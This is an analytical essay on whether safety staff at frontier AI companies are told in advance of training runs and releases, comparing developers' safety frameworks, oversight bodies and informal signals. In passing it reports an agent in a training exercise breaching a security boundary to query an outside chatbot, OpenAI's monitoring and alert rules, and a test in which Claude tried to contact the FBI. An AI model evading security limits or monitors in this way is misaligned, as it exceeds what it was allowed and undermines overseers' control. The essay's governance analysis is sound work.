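Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. If each chip can in theory do 10^15 operations per second and utilisation is 40%, 20,000 chips together do 8 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

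Real runs are on a similar scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and that the later H100 is about three times as good. If an A100 therefore does a third of 10^15 operations per second, again at 40% utilisation, training GPT-4 took about 2.6 to 2.9 × 10^25 operations. On this estimate, the run stayed well below the 10^26 threshold despite lasting about three months.

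Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more models, but for many of them, notice at the start of the run would come only days before the end. By the same formula, a run of 10^25 operations on 100,000 chips takes less than three days. Larger runs give more time unless the developer adds chips in proportion. A run of 10^27 operations would take 145 days even on 200,000 chips.

### From finished model to release

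The older models were released long after their training ended. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The post also says that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the release in September 2024.

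More recently, they write, companies have tended to release models fairly soon after training and testing, probably because of competition. GPT-4o's safety testers had about a week. Even with Mythos, which it did not at first plan to release, Anthropic published test results one month after it began using the model internally.

But the trend may already be turning. Buck and Anders expected that a company with a solid lead would feel less pressure to release its models. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that Anthropic had released none of them by early December. By then, the August model was at least three months old. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2.

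A model can be in internal use long before its release. GPT-4 was released seven months after the base model was finished, but it was available inside OpenAI for six of those months. That left about one month in which safety staff could have examined the finished base model before their colleagues had access to it.

### Whether the time is enough

How much of this time Ana can use depends on what she has to do. As an illustration, suppose her team needs three days to read the notice and plan its tests, ten to run them, four to write up the results, and then five to get a hearing from people who could change the decision, for a total of 22 days. If a surprising result made a second round of tests necessary, the total would rise to 32.

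| Interval | Length | Compared with 22 days |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 chips | 145 days | 123 days to spare |
| Run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 7 days to spare |
| Run of 10^25 operations on 100,000 chips | 3 days | 19 days short |
| GPT-4, end of pretraining to release | about 210 days | about 188 days to spare |
| GPT-4, end of pretraining to internal availability | about 30 days | about 8 days to spare |
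| o1, existence of the project to release | about 300 days | about 278 days to spare |
| GPT-4o, safety testing | about 7 days | about 15 days short |

The rows for training runs overstate how much of the warning Ana's team can use. During a run, the team can read the notice, prepare tests and try out copies of the model that the developer saves along the way, but it can't test the finished model until the run ends. Even with notice on the first day of a 29-day run, Ana would still need 19 days after the run to test the model, write up the results and be heard. If the company begins using the model internally a week after the run, she is 12 days short, despite five weeks' notice. Reinforcement learning after pretraining might let her recover some of that time, but it also changes the model she is testing.

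A fixed notice period is also less useful now that development is faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in the 22 days Ana needs as it made in 44 days the year before, and it may be more interested in its next model by the time she gets her hearing.

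### Waiting periods

A company can create lead time by making itself wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, Scripps News reports. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models as well.

Six weeks is 42 days, nearly twice what Ana needs. There is no model to test before pretraining, so safety staff would have to use the time on the plan for the run and on security. The delay also applies only to this run. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and any training that counts as research can start without waiting.

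The 14-day wait comes at a more useful time, after the model exists and before the company uses it to develop its successors. But it is too short for Ana. Even if she has read the notice beforehand and gets the model on the first morning, ten days of testing and four of writing up take her to the end of day 14, which leaves no time for anyone to hear her findings. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would leave room for a second round of tests.

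The wait also covers only research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and that Anthropic decides which category work belongs in. A team could start using the model on the first day for a project it describes as safety research. This may be reasonable, since safety researchers need early access, but it means the wait does not guarantee 14 days in which nobody uses the model.

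A waiting period gives lead time only to people who know that it has begun. Anthropic announced its delay of pretraining publicly, so an employee who first heard of it on 30 November still had between 32 and 62 days before a start in January. Anthropic's 14-day wait will begin each time a new frontier model finishes training, which is usually not a public event. The finish may also be hard to pinpoint, because developers keep training their models after the first usable version. Unless someone tells Ana that the wait has begun, it can end before she has heard of the model. If she finds out at the end of the tenth day, she has four days left, which is about enough to read the notice and plan the tests.

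## What the developers' written procedures promise

Nobody has to tell safety staff that a waiting period has begun unless a rule requires it. The developers wrote most of the relevant rules, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. These set out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and which safeguards it will apply to models that have them. They contain only a few sentences on who is told of a decision and when.

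### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The most detailed procedure is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which appears to be the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. It centres on the Risk Report, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report goes through up to five steps:

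1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. The company asks its staff for criticism of the draft, and usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough, and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models.
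4. They promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. If the argument for going ahead leans heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve the report as well. A marginal risk argument holds that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same one.

An ordinary member of the safety staff can therefore learn of the decision beforehand by helping to write the draft or by commenting on it. If she comments, her views also reach the two people who decide, and then the board. But Anthropic promises only to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" and does not name anyone it must ask, so Ana might comment on every report or on none.

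The reports also deal mainly with models already in use. Each covers the models that are public on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It covers internal models only if Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, because they might either act against human intentions in a high-stakes setting or automate research. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. The reports don't have to cover a model still in training until Anthropic deploys it.

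Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the policy states that reports do not accompany each new release. A training run can therefore begin and end between two reports. Earlier versions of the policy tied assessments more closely to model development. Version 2.0, from October 2024, called for a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after pretraining. That version did not provide for notice before a run either.

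Version 3.4 partly fills the gaps between reports by requiring separate analyses of single models. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that it could. The policy sets no deadline for that determination. If Anthropic's researchers started using a new model on 1 May and the company made its determination on 15 June, the analysis would be due by 15 July, after 75 days of use.

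For internal deployments, the policy mostly provides notice after the fact, which seems deliberate. In each Risk Report, the company must review its decisions since the previous report to deploy in-scope models internally, explain how it made them, and consider whether they still look reasonable. This review may well improve the next decision, but it doesn't let Ana test a model before her colleagues start using it.

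The policy also does not require Anthropic to announce a pretraining run. The company publicly disclosed the delay of its next one, but under its rules it could have started that run without telling most of its safety staff.

### Who at Anthropic reads the full report

Once a Risk Report is final, Anthropic shares the complete text with at least 200 employees. Everyone with regular clearance, the company's standard level of access to confidential information, gets a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with that clearance was entitled to the complete text. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that some information is material to the risk assessment but so sensitive that access to it should be more restricted, especially as the company grows.

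This is a reasonable worry, since a secret shared with thousands of people is unlikely to last. But by Anthropic's own description, the information it now withholds from most staff matters for judging the risk. The minimum is also a fixed number, so it covers a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. With 2,000 employees, 200 people are 10% of the staff, and with 8,000 they are 2.5%. The policy doesn't require any of the 200 to work on safety, though some probably would.

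Access to the complete text serves a different purpose from advance notice. Anthropic points out that employees who have it can object if the public version hides something important. This check on the company's honesty with outsiders can happen after the decision, so the policy sets no deadline for sending employees the report. When the policy requires external reviewers, they must receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it.

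All full-time Anthropic employees also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's goals for improving its safeguards. The roadmap need not identify the models Anthropic is about to train.

Only the Responsible Scaling Officer has to know in advance, because the officer's duties include approving relevant decisions on development and deployment. As with the sign-off form in Ana's company, the officer has to be told about a decision in order to approve it. How much this helps depends on which decisions count as "relevant", and the officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The policy does not oblige the officer to tell the safety teams anything before the decision.

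### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Under the normal procedure, the Trust and the board hear about a Risk Report promptly after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. This notice comes after the decision, though possibly before the training or release.

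When a marginal risk argument plays a major role in a report, the order is reversed, and the board and the Trust can stop the report by refusing to approve it. Presumably the same two executives first decide whether the argument plays a major role. A report that mentions competitors only in passing would go through without a vote. Competition between developers makes marginal risk arguments tempting, so the exception could come up fairly often.

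The Trust also gets regular briefings, which Anthropic (2026) made a formal requirement in April. They cover "plans and developments" related to the Risk Reports, including model training. This is the closest the policy comes to promising notice before a training run, because a briefing can cover plans before anyone carries them out. But "regularly" could mean every week or twice a year, and the policy doesn't require a briefing for any particular run. The trustees also aren't safety staff, and the policy doesn't provide for them to pass on what they hear.

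The Trust also has a right to notice under Anthropic's corporate charter. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Trust described provisions, attached to the Trust's special class of shares, that require the company to notify the Trust of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A merger would presumably qualify, but a training run of any size probably would not, because training models is Anthropic's normal business. The wording may have changed since then, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 and companies often adopt a new charter when they do.

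The Trust can probably enforce the charter right in court, but that right does not cover the events that matter to someone worried about a particular model. The policy's briefings do cover those events, but Anthropic could end them by amending the policy.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. The most recent, *Managing frontier AI risk*, was published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model advances to the next stage, a safety review must consider both the model and its safeguards.

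According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI tests a model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour before employees may use it outside its sealed research environment. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model would have acted. OpenAI runs more tests before a public release, and for its most capable models it also brings in outsiders and reviews the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use.

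The people who run these tests must know that a model may be about to move to the next stage. The review before internal deployment also comes at a sensible point, because the model is about to gain access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Reviewing at that point is a clear improvement on a rule that starts at public release.

But no stage comes before research, so the start of training does not trigger a stage review. OpenAI also counts a good deal of use as research. 日本時事新聞 reports that, to explain why the research stage needs tight controls, the company gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Most people would call that real work, but OpenAI apparently does not count it as internal deployment as long as it happens in a sealed environment, so the first stage review can come later.

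OpenAI may soon close part of this gap. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use to show that risks are acceptable. At the time of publication, OpenAI had early guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

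If OpenAI adopts such a rule, the people who write and check the documentation will have to know about the run before it continues. Other safety staff would benefit only if the rule also specifies who receives the document. The wording seems to leave out pretraining, and "continuing" suggests that a run could already be under way when the documentation is due.

### OpenAI's oversight bodies

The older rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last revised in April 2025. They give the main role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group receives a report on a dangerous capability and another on the safeguards against it, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation.

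The group therefore hears about a covered model before its deployment. Ordinary staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. This is useful to staff who already suspect that a launch is coming, but much less so to those who have never heard of the model, since they have no reason to ask.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes the group's role more loosely, saying only that the group "may" review the company's determinations. The reason could be that more decisions now need a review, and many are too small for a committee of leaders. The change could also mean that somebody chooses which decisions the group sees, which was the weak point in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 for legal compliance, says that risk assessment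 "may" take place during development.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version for covering the risks of misaligned models in internal use, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The same complaint applies to notice, because OpenAI sets no minimum lead time. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but the April 2025 version still appeared to be current in early December.

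The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, ranks above the Safety Advisory Group. It can demand stronger safeguards and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. He added that the committee asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions.

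Kolter had a professional interest in showing that his committee works, but the group that reports his testimony had no interest in flattering OpenAI, and it treats the committee's two requests for a delay as limited evidence of real oversight. The committee must have known about those releases in time to ask for a delay, which is better notice than the old board got when it learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. The requests don't show how often the committee heard too late, and because both concerned model releases, they provide no evidence about notice of training runs.

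### The one duty with a deadline

OpenAI has one precise rule for notifying safety staff, but it covers model behavior rather than executives' decisions. The rule is part of the monitoring OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face break-in. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

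This rule specifies an event, the recipients, a deadline and what the recipients are to do. An advance notice right would need the same parts, so OpenAI is evidently able to write one.

A real case came soon after the rule, on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a training exercise found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later, but that stopping the job took two and a half hours. That is well over the rule's half-hour limit, though the limit would not have applied if OpenAI classed the alert as less serious. The staff still learned of the problem quickly, and the company then suspended training and testing of its most capable model until 1 October.

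OpenAI can also announce decisions quickly. It published its finding about Astra's cyber capabilities in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching it. A company that can inform the public within a day can hardly argue that informing its own safety teams takes too long, though it could more plausibly cite secrecy.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

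The other large developers promise their staff even less. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company prepares a safety case and reviews it before an external launch. This version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. That is an important addition, but the reviewers are governance bodies within Google. Engineers who help with the safety case will learn of the plans through that work, but the framework does not require the company to tell their colleagues.

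Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, also leaves the decision to senior people. Researchers and reviewers assess a model's remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or demands further safeguards. If the model reaches the framework's high-risk threshold, Meta limits access to a core research team. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it means fewer people know about the model just when it has become dangerous, and a safety researcher outside the core team could be shut out.

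xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. It provides for risk owners, people with responsibility for a particular danger such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and for employees to report breaches anonymously. A risk owner could hardly do the job without hearing about new models. But the framework doesn't spell out when anyone must tell the risk owner about a run, and it doesn't give other staff a right to hear of one at all.

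### A promise is not a right

All of these are promises by a company about its own conduct. A right in the stronger sense would let a person who should have received notice have the duty enforced by someone outside the company's control, such as a court. Anthropic describes its policy as a voluntary framework. An employee who should have received a Risk Report and did not can file a noncompliance report, but she probably couldn't sue.

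The company can also change the promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the company issued five versions of the policy. It must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so staff may get no advance notice of losing an entitlement.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now argues that if one company held back alone, less careful competitors could set the pace. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, takes a milder view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that it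 is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow in practice.

GovAI's argument is fairly persuasive for a promise to stop training, since a company that stops could lose its place at the frontier. It is weaker for a promise to give the company's own safety staff two weeks' notice of a training run. Giving notice would mean some loss of secrecy but hardly any delay, and a company could do it even if its competitors didn't. Competition is therefore not much of a reason to leave notice out of these documents.

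Companies also miss their own targets without meaning harm. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because staff wanted to do them better. Three days hardly matter in an evaluation schedule, but a notice due three days before a launch would be useless if it came three days late. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but GovAI notes that Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

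### What silence in the documents means

A public framework leaves out much of how a company works. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, examined the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to see who is responsible for controlling AI agents inside each company. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), several important duties had no named owner, including the power to pause or restrict a model. The researchers found a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no role for withdrawing it.

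Help Net Security adds that someone inside may quietly hold these jobs. Safety staff may also get advance notice that the company never mentions in public, for example through a launch calendar that every safety researcher can read or a custom of announcing large runs at a weekly meeting. Public silence is therefore weak evidence that staff hear nothing, but much stronger evidence that they have no published promise to point to if the company drops the calendar or closes the meeting to them.

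The published frameworks do not appear to give ordinary safety staff a right to be told before a training run starts, and Anthropic's policy certainly doesn't. Where developers must give advance notice, the duty is almost always to tell executives, a committee or the board, and it usually concerns deployment. The table sets out the main duties at each developer.

| Developer | Recipient | Trigger event | Timing | Content | Exceptions and gaps |
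|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report is ready for approval | Before their decision | Report and feedback | Reports come every three to six months, not with each release |
| Anthropic | Board and Trust | The two executives approve the report | Promptly after the decision | Decision, report and internal feedback | Their own approval comes first if marginal risk plays a major role |
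| Anthropic | Trust | None; briefings are "regular" | No fixed interval | Plans and developments, including model training | Only matters related to Risk Reports |
| Anthropic | At least 200 employees | A Risk Report is final | After approval, no deadline | Complete report | No requirement to include safety staff |
| Anthropic | All regular-clearance staff | A Risk Report is final | After approval, no deadline | Report with minimal redactions | Highly sensitive information |
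| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | A covered model nears deployment | Before deployment, no minimum lead time | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Later wording says the group "may" review decisions |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Decisions that need oversight | Before at least some releases | Information for its final review | No published lead time |
| OpenAI | Employees who ask | A request | After the group's recommendation | Summary of results and recommendation | Highly sensitive information |
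| OpenAI | Safety, security and research teams | A model probably breaks a critical security boundary | Target of 30 minutes after detection | Alert from the monitors | Covers models' behaviour, not company decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Governance bodies | A model reaches a critical capability level | Before external launch, and before some internal deployment | Safety case | No promise to other staff |
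| Meta | Leadership team | A risk assessment is complete | Before approval | Remaining risk and safeguards | Access to high-risk models limited to a core team |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Risks in their area | No promise to other staff |

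## How staff learn of runs and releases without being told

Many people help prepare to train or launch a large model, and some of their colleagues will notice. Ana may therefore work out that a run or release is coming even if no rule entitles her to be told. The table lists the main signals. Public sources document a few of them, and the rest are inferred from how such work usually goes.

| Signal | How early it appears | Who sees it | What it leaves unclear | Basis |
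|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reservation | Weeks or months before a run | Research leaders and infrastructure staff | What the chips are for | Mostly inference |
| Code and configuration changes | Days or weeks before a run | Engineers with access to the training code | Whether this is a trial or the real run | Inference |
| Request for an evaluation | About one to four weeks before a release | Testers and the people who set up their access | Whether this version will launch, and when | Documented for outside testers |
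| Early internal access | After training, sometimes months before a release | Staff with permission to use the model | Whether the company will ever release it | Documented |
| Launch calendar | Weeks before a release | Product, sales and communications staff | Which dates will slip | Inference |
| Legal and marketing preparation | Weeks before a release | Lawyers and communications staff | Anything about training or internal use | Partly documented |
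| Talk among colleagues | At any time | Anyone with the right friends | Whether it is true | Documented by a few examples |

### Before a training run

Someone who can see the compute reservations probably learns of a pretraining run before almost anyone on the safety team. Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* describes compute allocation as part of the job of Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil. Outsiders don't know who else can see the reservations. Ana might notice a run because her jobs wait longer for chips, but a surge in customer demand would cause the same delay.

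Changes to the training code are more specific. A configuration file typically sets the model's size, the data and the number of chips, so an engineer who reads it can learn a lot about the planned run. But engineers rehearse large runs with smaller ones, often using the same code, so a change may not mean that a large run is about to start. Safety researchers may also have no reason to read the code.

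Anthropic's recent staff moves may have improved its safety teams' chances of hearing about runs. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These employees know what preparations for a run look like and whom to ask about them. That advantage will fade as their old teams change, and it depends on former colleagues being willing to talk.

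### Before a release

Early internal access is the best-documented signal, but it comes too late to give notice of a training run. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The employees who answered knew about the model they were using, but they could have learned of it only after its training had ended.

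Legal and marketing work starts before a launch. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Whoever prepares such a submission could have about a month's warning of the release. But the scheme is voluntary, and it doesn't cover models a company keeps for its own use.

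A launch calendar is easier to interpret than any of these signs, if Ana can see it. The invitations to the GPT-4o launch party gave staff much the same information. But launch dates can move, and internal deployments may never appear on the calendar.

Ana can hear news first from colleagues, but what they tell her can be wrong. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals, which excluded many of its own employees. Managers' explanations changed several times, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Some employees heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, while others heard about a serious security flaw. One asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Executives had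 less than 90 minutes to comply, so accurate information was harder to get than it would be for a planned launch. Still, nearly a week later many employees did not know what had caused the order, even though the whole company was talking about it.

### Supplying a step that the launch needs

Ana is in a much better position to learn of a launch if it can't go ahead without something she supplies. If she only watches for signs, a project lead loses nothing by staying silent. But if the launch needs her test results, the lead has to bring her the model or miss the date, so the people who most want to launch have the strongest reason to tell her.

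The dates when outside testers received models roughly show how much warning this provides. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists several. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had access to versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Of these schedules, only GPT-5's was long enough to fit Ana's illustrative 22 days.

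The company's own staff must have known at least as early, because someone had to prepare the access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's public summary. The people who do this work can tell that a release is probably close, but a safety researcher on another project doesn't see the work.

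Some in-house testers have a similarly secure place in the process. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also lists repeated evaluations as part of Anthropic's release decision. A new Claude model could hardly reach the public without the red team knowing about it.

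This works only if nobody can skip the step, which was the risk in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. It also depends on when the step happens. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes an alignment audit that had to precede the public release of any significantly more capable model. For new internal deployments, however, it says the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is complete. Auditors could therefore count on advance notice of a major release but not of internal use. Anthropic retired this goal in October 2026.

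Automation could also make Ana's step unnecessary. Anthropic compared an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards with entrants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is good for testing, but a company that can start the tests with a command needs to tell fewer people that it has something to test.

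A reorganisation can change who receives the requests. OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article's argument for the change is that warnings can get filed and forgotten in a central team. Testers who work beside the builders probably also hear about a model sooner. But no single team receives all the requests any more, so a safety researcher elsewhere in the company may have fewer people to ask.

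Training runs are harder to cover in this way because few of the steps before them require safety staff. Anthropic may be becoming an exception. Mathur reports that it is assessing significant algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. The assessors would learn of a new method early, perhaps before anyone had scheduled the run, but they might not learn the date. A run that used only familiar methods would not require their assessment.

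### What an insider's knowledge is worth

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tried to quantify the general advantage of working inside a frontier company. He imagined choosing between a job there, with all the private information it brings, and a crystal ball showing what he would know as an outsider some months later. He estimated that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the ball showed him 2.5 months ahead.

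Shlegeris's estimate is informal. He says he is not very sure of it and would like somebody to do a proper survey, though it is close to the median view of the company employees he asked. He also talks to researchers at these companies all the time, so an outsider with fewer contacts would presumably gain more from a job inside.

He reaches the number by considering three kinds of knowledge. Employees' biggest advantage is in safety work, such as how their company trains a model's character and what it does when alignment problems appear. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes next, but he thought this advantage had become small because companies were releasing models soon after testing them. Technical secrets matter least, in his view, because the companies have few of them and most don't affect safety. An exception was how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training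 data, which OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published it. Knowing this would have helped outsiders predict progress.

Shlegeris also guesses that working as a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher like himself and the company's chief executive. Some of the gap remains, partly because of compartmentalisation, which restricts knowledge of a project to cleared people.

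The 2.5-month estimate measures how useful all the information is together, and most of that value comes from knowing how the company works, so it doesn't mean staff get 75 days' notice of the next run. Ana could know exactly how her company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and still not know that a new run starts on Monday. The missing part of the gap might be mostly plans that only executives discuss. Even people who know about a launch can misjudge it, since Shlegeris notes that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who worked on it.

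His estimate could also be out of date, since Anthropic has kept several models internal for months. Keeping models internal makes an insider's knowledge of their capabilities more valuable, but he warned that gossip might dwindle as AI speeds up research.

### Compartmentalisation

OpenAI already restricts informal talk about projects through "information tenting", which limits each project to employees with specific clearance. During the development of o1, then known as Strawberry, staff could discuss the project only with others who had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the practice as walling off code, data and even conversations between teams. Ana might have found out through any of these three.

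Some employees found the rules almost impossible to work with. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing," and adds that OpenAI later refined the system. The remark suggests that a safety researcher with access to a project would know nearly everything about it, while one without access would lose most of the signals at once.

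Anthropic is also tightening internal access. Mathur reports that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. Staff clearance levels also determine how much of a Risk Report each person may read. A run on a restricted cluster might not appear in the ordinary queue for chips, and other engineers might not come across its code.

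Developers have good reasons for such barriers. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and limiting the number of people with access to the weights leaves fewer accounts to hack. Anthropic also recommends internal compartmentalisation to protect against the models themselves, since an AI system with wide access has more opportunities for sabotage. For models that can automate AI research, its policy recommends controls on how employees use them, which would apply even to the chief executive.

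Secrecy about methods can serve safety too. Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic by arguing that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show others how to go faster, ETV Bharat reports. This is a fairly strong argument for withholding technical details, but a weak one for hiding from Ana that a run is about to start, because she could know its date and approximate size without learning the methods.

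Official observers face these barriers too. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues working on alignment. But thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. In METR's earlier investigation, the company gave the researchers different codenames from the ones it used internally, so an investigator who overheard a model's internal name might not have recognised it.

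Governments can also cut off staff access to models. Financial Express reported that the order of June 2026 could have cut off Jan Leike, the German co-lead of Anthropic's alignment science team, from the company's best models. He would presumably still have heard about plans from colleagues, but he could not have learned about those models by using them.

### Anthropic's central logs

Anthropic is also building centralised records that could make up for part of this loss. It aims to have comprehensive records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, a state it calls "eyes on everything". AI systems would search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

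Critical activities would surely include training a frontier model. If the records also covered reservations and configuration changes, a simple automatic alert could notify Ana whenever someone prepared a run above a certain size. She would not have to depend on a project lead remembering to tell her, and it would be harder to hide a project by renaming it.

But Anthropic has not said publicly who may read the records. One purpose of the records is to catch disloyal insiders, so the company has reason to restrict them to a small security team. If that team doesn't pass anything on, Ana would be no better informed, even if the records were complete. If the records cover only what has already happened, even someone with full access would not learn of the run until it started.

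The volume of information is another difficulty. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs warns of METR's new access that "employee-level access means employee-level volume" and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up. Alerts for a few kinds of event would help more than permission to browse everything.

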